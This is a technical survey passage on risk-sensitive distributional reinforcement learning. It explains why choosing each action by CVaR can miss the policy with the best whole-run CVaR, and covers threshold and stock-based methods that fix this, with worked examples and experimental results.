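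Another set of experiments used language models that review their own answers. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, the state was the model's latest answer and its confidence. A fixed policy used the confidence to decide whether to ask the model to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer. The queries used response probabilities recorded beforehand instead of live models. With six calls per run, the plain method did worse than equal sampling for two of the six models. The anchored version's squared error was between 6% and 9% of equal sampling's, and was the lowest of all the methods for five models.

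The results on financial questions were more mixed. With three calls per run and larger budgets, the anchored version beat complete runs for the model Phi-4-mini, but complete runs were better for Qwen3-4B. Serious errors were rare on these questions, so the mean should have been nearly as informative as the tail. When Bourigault and colleagues replaced tail influence with influence on the mean, the error fell clearly in 15 of 16 comparisons. They suggest using the pilot to measure how much the two kinds of influence differ, and using the tail only when they differ greatly.

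The method stores the distribution on a fixed grid of returns, as C51 does, which causes errors that better sampling does not remove. The grid can shift the CVaR by up to the number of steps times the grid spacing, which is 8 for a run of 20 steps with a spacing of 0.4.

### Ranking by very rare losses

For losses so rare that the budget is unlikely to produce a single example, comparing raw frequencies becomes useless. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, study this problem for heavy-tailed losses, whose probability falls off only as a power of their size:

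$$\frac{\Pr(L > tx)}{\Pr(L > t)} \to x^{-1/\beta} \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $L$ is a loss, so larger is worse, and the tail index $\beta$ is higher for heavier tails. Ahn and Kim proved that the policy with the lowest tail index is also the safest by tail probability, VaR and CVaR when the losses considered are extreme enough. An evaluator can therefore compare tail indices, which can be estimated from moderately large losses. The estimate is the average of $\log(L/c)$ over all losses above a moderate cut-off $c$.

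For example, suppose losses exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-2}$ under one policy and $x^{-2.5}$ under another, for $x$ above 1. The tail indices are 0.5 and 0.4. A loss above 1,000 has a probability of one in a million under the first policy and about one in 32 million under the second, so 10,000 runs of each will almost certainly contain no such loss. But about 100 runs of the first policy and 32 of the second will have losses above 10. Estimating the tail indices from these losses gives standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.07, so comparing the estimates identifies the safer policy about seven times in eight.

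Ahn and Kim proved a general version of this contrast, in which the threshold for a catastrophe grows as a power of the total number of runs. If the exponent is larger than the lowest tail index among the other policies, the probability of failing to single out the safest policy tends to 1 for raw tail frequencies and to 0 for a comparison of tail indices. When policies are ranked by CVaR at increasingly extreme levels, the ordinary estimates may eventually succeed too, but once the budget is large enough, they are more likely to err than a comparison of tail indices. For less extreme losses, the ordinary estimates may be better. Ahn and Kim also give a sampling rule that uses results as they come in to decide how many runs each policy should receive.

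The approach assumes that moderate losses follow the same pattern as catastrophic ones. This may be reasonable for financial losses or waiting times. It cannot hold when rewards are bounded and discounted, because the total loss then has a maximum, above which the probability is zero. Tail indices also cannot distinguish between policies that tie for the lowest index. Ahn and Kim's improved rule handles such ties by estimating a quantile at a less extreme level and using the tail index to extrapolate from it.

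## Why choosing each action cautiously can miss the best-ranked policy

An engineer can rank finished controllers by risk just by estimating each one's return distribution, but an agent that is still learning has to build its policy one action at a time. If the agent chooses cautiously by scoring each action with a risk measure instead of its average return, the resulting policy may not be the one whose complete runs score best on that measure, even if every predicted distribution is exactly right.

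### Risk-greedy action selection

Dabney and colleagues set out the common recipe in 2018, when they introduced IQN. The agent learns the return distribution of every action, and in state $s$ it takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \rho\bigl(Z(s,a)\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the risk measure. It uses the same rule to pick the next action in its learning targets, so the predictions describe an agent that will go on choosing cautiously.

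To score an action by its mean, an IQN agent averages the predicted returns at 32 quantile levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. To score it by CVaR, the agent draws the levels between 0 and $\alpha$ instead. The loss function stays the same.

Dabney and colleagues tested several risk measures on six Atari games. Two cautious agents, one of which used CVaR at level 0.1, clearly beat the ordinary agent on Asterix and Assault, but the CVaR agent did somewhat worse than the ordinary agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did significantly worse than the ordinary one on three of the six games. This may be because caution keeps an agent alive longer, which earns more points in many games. Because these scores were averages, they provide little evidence about whether caution improved the worst runs. Dabney and colleagues also left open whether the method converges to anything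 optimal.

### A task where the recipe works well

The best recent evidence for the recipe comes from a spaceflight simulation in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026). A spacecraft starts at one of five targets in low Earth orbit and has 25 days to inspect as many of the others as it can. An ordinary inspection earns the target's value, between 1 and 4. A high-risk inspection earns 2.5 more if it succeeds, but it fails with probability 0.15, and a failure carries a penalty of 8.

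For a target worth 2.5, a high-risk inspection returns 5 or −8, with a mean of 3.05 and a variance of about 21.5. An agent that maximises the mean chooses it over an ordinary inspection of a target with the same value. Abdin's agent, a QR-DQN with 200 quantiles, scored each action by its mean return minus $\lambda$ times the variance. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the high-risk inspection scores about −3.4 and the ordinary one scores 2.5.

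Abdin evaluated each agent on the same 4,000 missions and averaged the results over three training seeds:

| Agent | Mean return | Variance | 0.1 quantile | Missions with a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (mean only) | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |

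The most cautious agent gave up about a quarter of the mean return and cut the share of missions that ended in a loss by about 40%. Abdin could also list every possible order of visits, because there were so few targets, and calculate the highest mean return achievable at each level of variance. The learned policies reached 94% to 96% of that maximum.

Abdin acknowledges that the mean-variance criterion breaks the principle of optimality, and therefore relies on experiments to judge the policies. But this task has an unusual structure that largely removes the difficulty. The outcome of an inspection changes only the reward, not where the spacecraft can go next, and the outcomes of different inspections are independent. The mean and variance of a mission's total reward are therefore both sums over its inspections, and so is the score. As a result, for a given set of targets, the best-scoring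 choice for the rest of the mission is also best for the mission as a whole.

### A task where more caution meant more collisions

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, simulated a surface vehicle that uses sonar to find its way past obstacles and through whirlpools it cannot see. They trained IQN to maximise the average return and introduced CVaR only afterwards, when the finished agent chose its actions. The share of successful trips fell as the agent became more cautious:

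| CVaR level when acting | Success, easy setting | Success, hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |

In the easy setting, only 1.3% of trips at level 0.25 ran out of time, so nearly all the failures came from colliding or leaving the permitted area. Successful trips took 83 seconds on average, compared with 35 for the risk-neutral agent. An agent that avoids the worst-looking move at every moment may spend much longer among the hazards.

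The cautious agent probably had a lower CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, even though CVaR was its own criterion. Its average reward in the easy setting was −117, and CVaR can never exceed the mean, so its CVaR was at most −117. The risk-neutral agent averaged 76 and failed in only about 7% of its trips, so its worst quarter is unlikely to have averaged less than −117.

However, this experiment tests only half of the method, because the agent's predictions assumed that it would maximise the average after the next action, and it did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results at level 0.25 to the agent ignoring three quarters of the predicted distribution. Their own agent, trained with varied weights on the quantiles, succeeded in 96.7% of easy trips at level 0.75 but only 8.7% at level 0.25.

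Moderate caution can still help. In a second task, with a small drone indoors, Zhang and colleagues varied the CVaR level between training episodes. With this training, the best fixed level for plain IQN was 0.5, with a success rate of 70%. All these results come from simulations, and they cover success and collisions rather than the CVaR of whole runs. To test whether the recipe optimises the measure it uses, we need cases in which the best policy is known.

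### Static and dynamic risk

Suppose a user wants the policy with the best CVaR. This can mean two different things. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the return of the whole run:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\bigr)$$

Dynamic CVaR applies it at every step. Working backwards from the end of the run, it gives each state a single risk-adjusted value, and the value of a state is the CVaR of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

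$$D^\pi(s) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(R + \gamma\, D^\pi(S')\bigr)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, static and dynamic CVaR both reduce to the expected return. At lower levels they usually differ, because dynamic CVaR reduces the distribution of returns from each next state to one number before applying CVaR again.

Most people who talk about the worst 5% of runs mean static risk. Its drawback is time inconsistency: a plan can be best at the start but no longer best, by the same measure, halfway through. The best policy may also have to depend on the rewards collected so far.

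Dynamic risk avoids this by construction. Ruszczyński showed in 2010 that a dynamic risk objective always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and the corresponding update is a $\gamma$-contraction, so an agent can find that policy by repeating the update. But the resulting number is hard to interpret, because after two steps it is a tail average of tail averages, which does not correspond to any particular fraction of runs.

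The recipe combines features of static and dynamic CVaR. An agent following it evaluates each action by the future as seen from the current state, as in dynamic CVaR, but passes the full return distribution back to the preceding state, which dynamic CVaR does not do. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that such an agent can fail to find both the policy that is optimal for static CVaR and the one that is optimal for dynamic CVaR.

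### A counterexample with two states

Suppose a run starts with a chance event and has no discounting. With probability 0.7, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. With probability 0.3, it receives nothing and moves to a second state, where it has two actions. Action A1 gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Action A2 always gives a reward of 0.05. The user wants the best CVaR at level 0.2.

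In the second state, the worst fifth of A1's outcomes are all 0, because A1 returns 0 with probability 0.3. A1's CVaR is therefore 0, while A2's is 0.05, so the risk-greedy agent takes A2. Over the whole run, the agent gets 0.05 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, for a CVaR of 0.05.

If the agent always took A1, the run would return 0 only when chance went against it twice, which has a probability of $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. The worst fifth of runs would then contain returns of 0 with a total probability of 0.09 and returns of 1 with a probability of 0.11. The CVaR would be

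$$\frac{0.09 \times 0 + 0.11 \times 1}{0.2} = 0.55$$

which is eleven times as high. A1 also has the higher mean, so an agent that ignored risk altogether would have found the most cautious policy, while the agent designed to be cautious missed it.

Errors in the learned distributions play no part in this, since the calculation uses the true ones. Nor does the agent lack memory, because "always take A1" depends only on the current state. The mistake lies in the level. Only 30% of runs reach the second state, and under either action they include all the runs that go badly. The worst 20% of all runs are therefore the worst two thirds of the runs that pass through that state. At level 2/3, A1 scores

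$$\frac{2/3 - 0.3}{2/3} = 0.55$$

and A2 scores 0.05, which is the correct comparison. The agent looks at the worst fifth from wherever it stands, but the tail of the whole run is not the tail seen from a later state.

Choosing one better level for every state does not fix this, because in other problems the right level differs from state to state. The right level also depends on how the agent behaves elsewhere, since a policy that makes other branches riskier changes which runs are in the worst fifth.

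With these payments, the agent makes the wrong choice at any level between about 0.095 and 0.316, so the example does not depend on finely tuned numbers. The loss can also be larger. If both bad events have probability 0.1, A2 pays 0.01, and the level is 0.09, the risk-greedy policy has a CVaR of 0.01, compared with 0.89 for the best policy.

### The recipe does not optimise dynamic risk either

Lim and Malik's other examples show that the agent does not optimise dynamic CVaR, so it cannot be defended as pursuing that separate, legitimate aim.

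Suppose the agent now chooses at the start between a sure 0.05 and a two-stage lottery. Each stage goes badly with probability 0.3, and the lottery pays 0 if both stages go badly and 1 otherwise. At level 0.2, dynamic CVaR values the lottery at 0. After a bad first stage, the worst fifth of outcomes are all 0, so that state is worth 0. The agent reaches that state with probability 0.3, so it also fills the worst fifth when the lottery is valued from the start. The best policy by dynamic CVaR is therefore to take the 0.05.

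The risk-greedy agent enters the lottery because it compares whole return distributions at the start, and the lottery's true CVaR is 0.55, as before. This choice is optimal under static CVaR but not under dynamic CVaR, which greatly undervalues the lottery because it counts the bad outcome of each stage in full.

Dynamic CVaR can also overrate a policy. Suppose the lottery instead pays 1 only if both stages go well, each stage goes well with probability 0.6, and the level is 0.5. After a good first stage, the remaining payment is 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, so the worst half of outcomes averages $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. At the start, the value is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 with probability 0.6, which gives a dynamic CVaR of $0.1 \times 0.2/0.5 = 0.04$. But the lottery pays nothing in 64% of runs, so its static CVaR is 0. Dynamic CVaR therefore ranks the lottery above a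 sure payment of 0.02, while static CVaR ranks it below.

| Policy | Level | Dynamic CVaR | CVaR of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that fails only if both stages go badly | 0.2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Lottery that pays only if both stages go well | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |

A user who cares about whole runs therefore cannot treat dynamic CVaR as a safe lower estimate. It suits people who must be able to defend each decision by the same standard when they make it, whatever came before, but its value is not the average of the worst runs.

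### What the failure costs in practice

Lim and Malik also measured the effect in tasks that they did not construct as counterexamples. In the simplest, an agent makes three successive choices between two normally distributed rewards, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9.

Always choosing the riskier reward is the best fixed plan for the whole run at CVaR levels above about 0.63, but for the last decision alone, the riskier reward is better only above about 0.83. The thresholds differ because good outcomes partly offset bad ones when rewards are independent, so over several decisions the riskier reward's advantage in mean grows faster than its disadvantage in spread. Between the two thresholds, the risk-greedy agent chooses the safer reward on the last decision when it should choose the riskier one. Lim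 and Malik's own algorithm, which keeps track of past reward, had a higher CVaR at every level they tested.

They found the same ranking in a trading task. The agent holds a right to sell a stock at a fixed price and decides each day, for up to 100 days, whether to use it or wait. They fitted a price simulator to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015 and tested the policies on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019. The risk-greedy agent scored lower across the range of levels, and the gap was widest at the low levels where caution matters most. The test on real prices was small, with ten 100-day periods per stock.

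In Lim and Malik's experiment on the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps, the risk-greedy agent had a lower mean return and a lower CVaR at level 0.25 than an agent that maximised the average. Asterix was one of the two games on which caution raised the average score in the IQN trials. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Lim and Malik trained for much less time and measured discounted returns, which depend mostly on the early part of the game. Their result shows that the harm from choosing each action cautiously can outweigh the benefit outside constructed examples, but one game and three random seeds are too few to show that it usually does.

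### Which risk measures survive

These failures all concern CVaR, but another risk measure might avoid them. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) considered problems with a finite number of steps and no discounting. They studied an idealized agent that knows the environment, stores every distribution exactly, and works backwards from the last step, taking the best-scoring action in each state. They worked out exactly for which measures this procedure finds the best policy in every such environment.

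Among measures that vary continuously with the return distribution (in Wasserstein distance), only those that rank policies the same way as the mean or entropic risk ensure that choosing each action by the measure finds the best-ranked policy in every environment. The mean has an affine (straight-line) utility function, and entropic risk has an exponential one. With any other continuous measure, including CVaR, choosing actions this way misses the best-ranked policy in some environment.

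The proof starts with two small environments. In one, chance sends the agent either to a state where it chooses between two return distributions or to a state with a fixed third distribution. The agent ignores the third distribution when it chooses, so it will choose wrongly if mixing in that distribution can reverse the order of the other two. The measure must therefore satisfy independence, the axiom of expected utility that CVaR violates. Lim and Malik's two-state problem has this form. A certain return of 0.05 scores higher than A1 alone, but A1 scores higher when each is mixed with a 70% chance of a return of 1.

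In the other environment, the agent first receives a fixed reward $c$ and then chooses between two distributions. Because it ignores $c$ when choosing, its choice is reliably best only if adding a constant to every return never reverses the order of the distributions. CVaR meets this condition, but the probability of reaching a target does not. The person who owes 8 and has already received 3 should take a sure 5, but a risk-greedy agent that considers only future payments gambles instead because 5 is less than 8.

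By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous measure that satisfies independence must rank distributions by the average of some utility function $f$. To see which functions remain, let $\varphi(h)$ be the sure payment that the user values exactly as much as a fair toss for 0 or $h$. Adding any amount $x$ to all the payments must preserve the tie:

$$\tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x+h) = f\bigl(x + \varphi(h)\bigr)$$

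Differentiating twice with respect to $h$ and setting $h = 0$ gives

$$f''(x) = k\, f'(x)$$

with the same constant $k$ for every $x$. If $k = 0$, the solution is a straight line. Otherwise it is an exponential function, and no other solutions exist.

Exponential utility works because rewards already received never change the agent's ranking of the remaining options. In the two-state problem, A1 ranks above A2 under entropic risk with $\beta = -10$, both from the second state (0.12 against 0.05) and over the whole run (0.24 against 0.17). With the much more cautious $\beta = -50$, A2 ranks above A1 in both cases. The user may disagree with either choice of $\beta$, but the agent finds the policy that ranks first under each.

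The theorem weakens the argument that learning full distributions makes new objectives possible. Howard and Matheson published a Bellman equation for exponential utility in 1972 that needs only one number per state, so the measures that the recipe can optimise exactly do not require learning the distribution.

The theorem doesn't cover value-at-risk, which can jump when the distribution changes slightly, but value-at-risk also fails the independence test. Discounting adds another problem. A return that begins $h$ steps into the run counts only $\gamma^h$ times as much at the start, so an agent with the same $\beta$ at every step would be too cautious about later rewards. Chung and Sobel's 1987 method corrects for this by changing the exponential function from step to step, but the resulting policy depends on the time as well as the state.

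The theorem rules out a guarantee for every environment, but choosing each action cautiously can still find the best-ranked policy in particular problems. It nearly did in Abdin's inspection task, and it did in the machine-replacement problem where C51 and IQN found the policy with the best CVaR. Marthe and colleagues also point out that cautious action selection sometimes leads to a higher average return or faster learning, perhaps because it changes which actions the agent explores. These benefits are a good reason to use it in training, but they don't show that the final policy ranks first by the chosen measure. To show that, a user has to evaluate the policy's complete runs against alternatives.

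In a 2026 thesis, Marthe builds a method on the theorem. Policies that are optimal for entropic risk can be found exactly, so the method computes them for the whole range of $\beta$ and uses them as candidates for other objectives, such as CVaR or the probability of reaching a target. In its simplest form, the method goes back to ranking a fixed set of complete policies. In the two-state problem, the candidates include "always take A1", and comparing the CVaR of whole runs selects it. In general, the result is only approximate, because the policy with the best CVaR may not be among the candidates.

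### When only the rewards are random

In the two-state problem, the state the agent reaches is random. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, showed that choosing each action cautiously can fail just as badly when every action leads to a known state and only the rewards are random.

Their example has two decisions in a row, without discounting. Each time, the agent can accept a sure loss of 5 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The criterion is CVaR at level 0.1. At the second decision, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is −10, so the agent accepts the sure loss of 5. At the first decision, it includes that later loss in both totals, which gives −15 for the gamble's worst tenth and −10 for the sure loss. It therefore accepts the sure loss again and loses 10 on every run.

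If it gambled both times, it would receive 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The CVaR would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-20) + 0.09 \times 90}{0.1} = 79$$

A single gamble fails often enough that the worst tenth of its outcomes are all failures, but two gambles rarely both fail, and one success more than makes up for one failure. The agent misses this benefit because it rejects the second gamble before it considers the first. Dynamic CVaR leads to the same poor choice here.

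Zhou and colleagues also proved that the recipe's updates do not always bring the risk scores of different guesses closer together. Ties between actions can make estimates of CVaR unstable, though they do no harm to estimates of the average return. If the safe action has a reward of −10 instead of −5, both actions score −10 at the second decision. Gambling at the first decision then scores either 79 or −20, depending on how the agent breaks the tie. If the agent breaks it differently from one update to the next, the estimate may never settle.

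Their proposed remedy, Trajectory Q-Learning (TQL), scores an action by the distribution of the whole run's return, including the rewards from earlier steps. A neural network with memory predicts this distribution from the sequence of states and actions so far. After a first gamble, the total return has a CVaR of 79 if the agent gambles again and −15 if it plays safe, so TQL gambles again.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world. Each step gave a reward of -2, blue squares gave 20, yellow squares gave 100 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise, and orange squares gave -100. At level 0.1, one yellow square scores lower than one blue square (0 against 20), but three yellow squares together score higher than three blue ones (84 against 60). IQN worked out its route from the last move to the first and settled on the blue squares. Lim and Malik's algorithm did slightly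 better, and TQL found the best route.

Zhou and colleagues added random penalties to Mountain-Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. TQL clearly beat a risk-greedy agent when the penalties were large and performed similarly when they were small. Both tasks are toy problems, and the theory assumes that the next state is never random, which excludes Lim and Malik's two-state problem.

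TQL's guarantee is also limited because its record of the past contains the states and actions but not the rewards the agent received. Leaving out the rewards is why the method works in the example with two gambles. If the record showed that the first gamble had paid 100, both options at the second decision would rise by 100, and the safe one would again have the better CVaR. TQL instead treats the first reward as still unknown, so it assesses the risk of the whole run. But it can then find only the best plan that doesn't react to the rewards received, which is not always the best policy.

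For example, suppose a run begins with a reward of 0 or 10, each with probability one half. The agent then chooses between a sure 2 and a fair toss for 0 or 6, and the criterion is CVaR at level 0.75. Always taking the 2 and always tossing both score 5.33. Tossing after a 0 and taking the sure 2 after a 10 scores 6.

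## Ranking whole runs by keeping track of past reward

To find that last plan, the agent must take into account whether its first reward was 0 or 10. The state does not record this, because the agent faces the same two options in both cases. Adding a running record of past reward, called the stock, to the state solves this problem.

### Bäuerle and Ott's threshold method

In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott showed how a stock lets an agent find the policy with the best CVaR over whole runs. They built on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, whose target $s$ now serves as a threshold for the run. Searching over policies and thresholds together gives

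$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z^\pi) = \max_s \Bigl\{\, s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s - Z^\pi)_+\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

where $Z^\pi$ is the return of a whole run under policy $\pi$. For a fixed threshold, the inner search looks for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall. The expected shortfall is an average over runs, so the agent can work backwards from the end as usual, provided it knows how far it still is from the threshold. An outer search then compares thresholds.

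In the example with a first reward of 0 or 10, an agent with a threshold of 12 still needs 12 after a 0. The sure 2 leaves a shortfall of 10, while the toss for 0 or 6 leaves 12 or 6, an average of 9, so the agent chooses the toss. After a 10, it needs only 2 more. The sure 2 leaves no shortfall and the toss leaves an average of 1, so the agent takes the 2. The expected shortfall of the whole run is $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$, and the CVaR at level 0.75 is $12 - 4.5/0.75 = 6$.

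The method also solves the two-state problem on which risk-greedy action selection fails. With a threshold of 1, an agent that reaches the second state has received nothing and still needs 1. Action A1 gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, so its expected shortfall is 0.3. Action A2 always gives 0.05, so its shortfall is 0.95, and the agent takes A1. This state is reached in 30% of runs, so the expected shortfall over the whole run is 0.09. The CVaR at level 0.2 is $1 - 0.09/0.2 = 0.55$, which is the best possible value.

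The outer search can get stuck at a local maximum. With a threshold of 0.05, A2 has no shortfall, so the agent takes it and gets a CVaR of 0.05. As the threshold rises, the value in the formula first falls to about 0.04 and then climbs to 0.55 at a threshold of 1. Lim and Malik describe a version of the method that finds the best policy for the current threshold, moves the threshold to that policy's $\alpha$-quantile, and repeats. If it starts at 0.05, it selects A2. The resulting policy's 0.2-quantile is again 0.05, so the search stops. Trying a grid of thresholds avoids this problem.

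The threshold stays fixed during a run, and only the distance to it changes. The agent therefore keeps to the plan it made at the start, even if recalculating CVaR halfway through would lead to a different action.

### Value iteration with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues extended the idea from CVaR to many other objectives, using return distributions. They start the stock $c$ at minus the threshold and update it after each reward:

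$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

The update divides by $\gamma$ because later rewards count for less, so the agent needs more of them to close the same gap. Suppose the threshold is 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. After a reward of 1, the stock is $(-10 + 1)/0.9 = -10$. The agent still needs a return of 10 from the next step onwards, since $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$.

If $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, then

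$$c_t + G_t = \gamma^{-t}\,(c_0 + G_0)$$

At every step, the stock plus the future return equals the whole run's return relative to the threshold, scaled up by a known factor. An agent that controls the distribution of this sum therefore also controls the distribution of the whole run's return.

Distributional value iteration stores a return distribution for every combination of state and stock. In each round, the agent does the following for every combination:

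1. For each action, it works out the distribution of the reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next state, using the distribution stored for that state and the updated stock.
2. It adds the current stock to every return and scores the result by the objective.
3. It stores the return distribution of the action with the best score.

For CVaR, the score is the average of $\min(x, 0)$, the negative of the expected shortfall. In the second state of the two-state problem, with a stock of −1, A1 scores −0.3 and A2 scores −0.95.

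If runs have at most $n$ steps, the result is optimal after $n$ rounds. With discounting and no time limit, the expected shortfall after $n$ rounds is too high by at most $\gamma^n$ times the largest Wasserstein distance between the initial guesses and any policy's true distributions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds reduce this bound by 99%. The CVaR formula divides the shortfall by $\alpha$, which multiplies the remaining error by 20 at $\alpha = 0.05$. As with the average return, ties can keep the distributions themselves from converging.

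### Three conditions on the objective

The method does not work for every objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues identify three conditions that together are enough.

"Indifference to mixtures" requires that if one set of return distributions scores at least as high as another from every state and stock, it also does so when the state and stock are chosen at random. Otherwise, an agent that improves its choice in each state could make the run as a whole worse. CVaR fails this condition, as the two-state problem shows.

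"Indifference to $\gamma$" means that multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ never reverses a ranking. The agent needs this property because it compares actions on the enlarged scale of step $t$, while the user cares about the scale at the start. Expected shortfall has it because it shrinks in proportion to the returns. Entropic risk does not, and neither does the probability of beating the threshold by at least 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a surplus of 1 on the scale of step 10 is worth only 0.35 at the start, so the agent would count a success that had not occurred.

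Lipschitz continuity matters only when runs have no time limit. It requires the scores of two return distributions to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between them. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1, which ends the run, or wait a step for no reward, and its objective is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one step doesn't lower this probability, because the discounted reward will still be positive. The same is true at every later step, so the agent may wait forever and get 0. With a Lipschitz objective, the shrinking reward would lower the score.

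The first two conditions are also necessary. If an objective violates either, there is an environment in which an agent that knows the optimal return distributions can still choose a suboptimal action. Whether every successful objective without a time limit must be Lipschitz is an open question.

Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures, so the method can optimise any of them in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Without a stock, only the linear and exponential utilities of Marthe's theorem work.

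CVaR meets the second and third conditions but not the first. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that any objective meeting both the first and the third is an expected utility, and CVaR is not one. However, only the choice of threshold keeps CVaR from being an average. Bäuerle and Ott's method chooses the threshold before the run begins, outside the recursion, so the recursion only computes an expected shortfall, which meets all three conditions.

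### Tests in gridworlds and Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the approach with neural networks by giving QR-DQN the stock as an extra input. They trained the resulting agent, DηN, with many different starting stocks, so a user can choose the threshold after training.

In the first experiment, the agent had to achieve a target return exactly and was penalised for the distance from it in either direction. The environment was a small grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and the targets were eight returns between −8 and 7. The average return was within 0.15 of each target.

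The CVaR experiment used a grid with a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3. Both cells next to the risky exit carried a penalty of 2 with probability one half. The agent took the safe exit at low levels of $\alpha$ and chose the risky one more often as $\alpha$ rose, as it should. However, the shortest path to the risky exit returns about 2.98 without the penalty and 0.99 with it, while the safe exit returns 0.99. Because of discounting, the bad outcome is worse than the safe exit, but only by about 0.006, so an agent that ignored the risk would have lost almost nothing in CVaR.

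In some runs the agent got a return of 0, which is poor at any level. Estimation errors had led it to predict no shortfall for any action, so all actions tied and it moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by $\gamma$ enlarged its deficit until it could no longer reach the threshold.

Another grid showed how errors can make an agent too cautious. The agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a floor, and each unit below the floor counted against it as much as 50 steps. With a floor of −7, the best route takes three steps and stays above the floor. The agent averaged 3.4 steps. Raising the penalty to 500 steps should hardly matter to an agent with exact predictions, but the average rose to 6.0. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the larger penalty magnified small errors in the predicted shortfall.

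In the Atari game Pong, they asked the agent for particular discounted scores. For six requests between −4 and 2, its average was within 0.23 of the requested score, but when they asked for 4 it reached only 2.26. They had to shorten each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because discounting meant that later points had almost no effect on the return. They also used what they call stock editing. The game behaves the same whatever the stock, so they could take each recorded sequence, replace its starting stock with a random one and recalculate the later stocks. Without this extra variety, they could not reproduce the results.

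The Pong experiment is good evidence that a network can use a stock in a visually complex task. Its objective was to finish close to a given score and did not target the worst runs, so it provides no evidence about caution.

### When an ordinary reward does the same job

Once the threshold is fixed, the agent may not need a distribution at all. Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to convert a suitable expected utility into an ordinary reward on the enlarged state. For CVaR, the new reward is

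$$\tilde r = \min(c + r,\, 0) - \min(c,\, 0)$$

This is the amount by which the original reward $r$ reduces the deficit. With a stock of −10, a reward of 4 counts in full. With a stock of −1, the same reward counts as 1, because the rest raises the stock above the threshold. With a stock of 3, a loss of 5 counts as −2.

When the agent adds up these rewards with discounting, each deficit cancels against the next, leaving $\min(c_0 + G_0, 0) - \min(c_0, 0)$. The second term is the same for every policy, so maximising the average of the new reward is the same as minimising the expected shortfall. In the two-state problem, A1 earns 0.7 on average in the second state and A2 earns 0.05, so ordinary Q-learning would find A1.

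Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, arrive at the same reward while solving a practical problem with Bäuerle and Ott's method. In the original version, the agent gets no reward until the end of the run, when it learns its shortfall. A run without a time limit never ends, so an agent that starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere updates each estimate to $\gamma \times 0 = 0$ and learns nothing. Bäuerle and Ott avoid this by requiring initial estimates of a particular form, which is hard to enforce in a neural network. With the new reward, the update is a $\gamma$-contraction from any bounded initial estimate.

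Muni and colleagues also show that only a limited range of stocks matters. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, a deficit larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is beyond repair and a surplus of that size is safe, so the agent can treat all more extreme stocks alike. It can then divide the range into a grid with spacing $\Delta$. For rewards that are never positive, rounding the stock to the grid costs at most

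$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

in CVaR. With rewards between −1 and 0, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a spacing of 0.001, the loss at level 0.05 is at most 0.18.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that crosses a grid with craters, with a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per crater. A single training run with 5,000 stock levels covered every level of $\alpha$, because changing the level only changes the starting stock. At low levels, the learned policies had a better CVaR than the policy with the best average return, and they entered fewer craters. Q-learning closely matched exact planning except at levels between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from the short route to a longer, safer one. All these tests stored values in tables, so they don't show how well the reward works with a neural network.

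A scalar reward can express caution over a long run, but only if it depends on the stock and the designer knows the right threshold. That threshold is a quantile of the best policy's return, which depends on the environment, so a designer cannot use the same reward in every environment.

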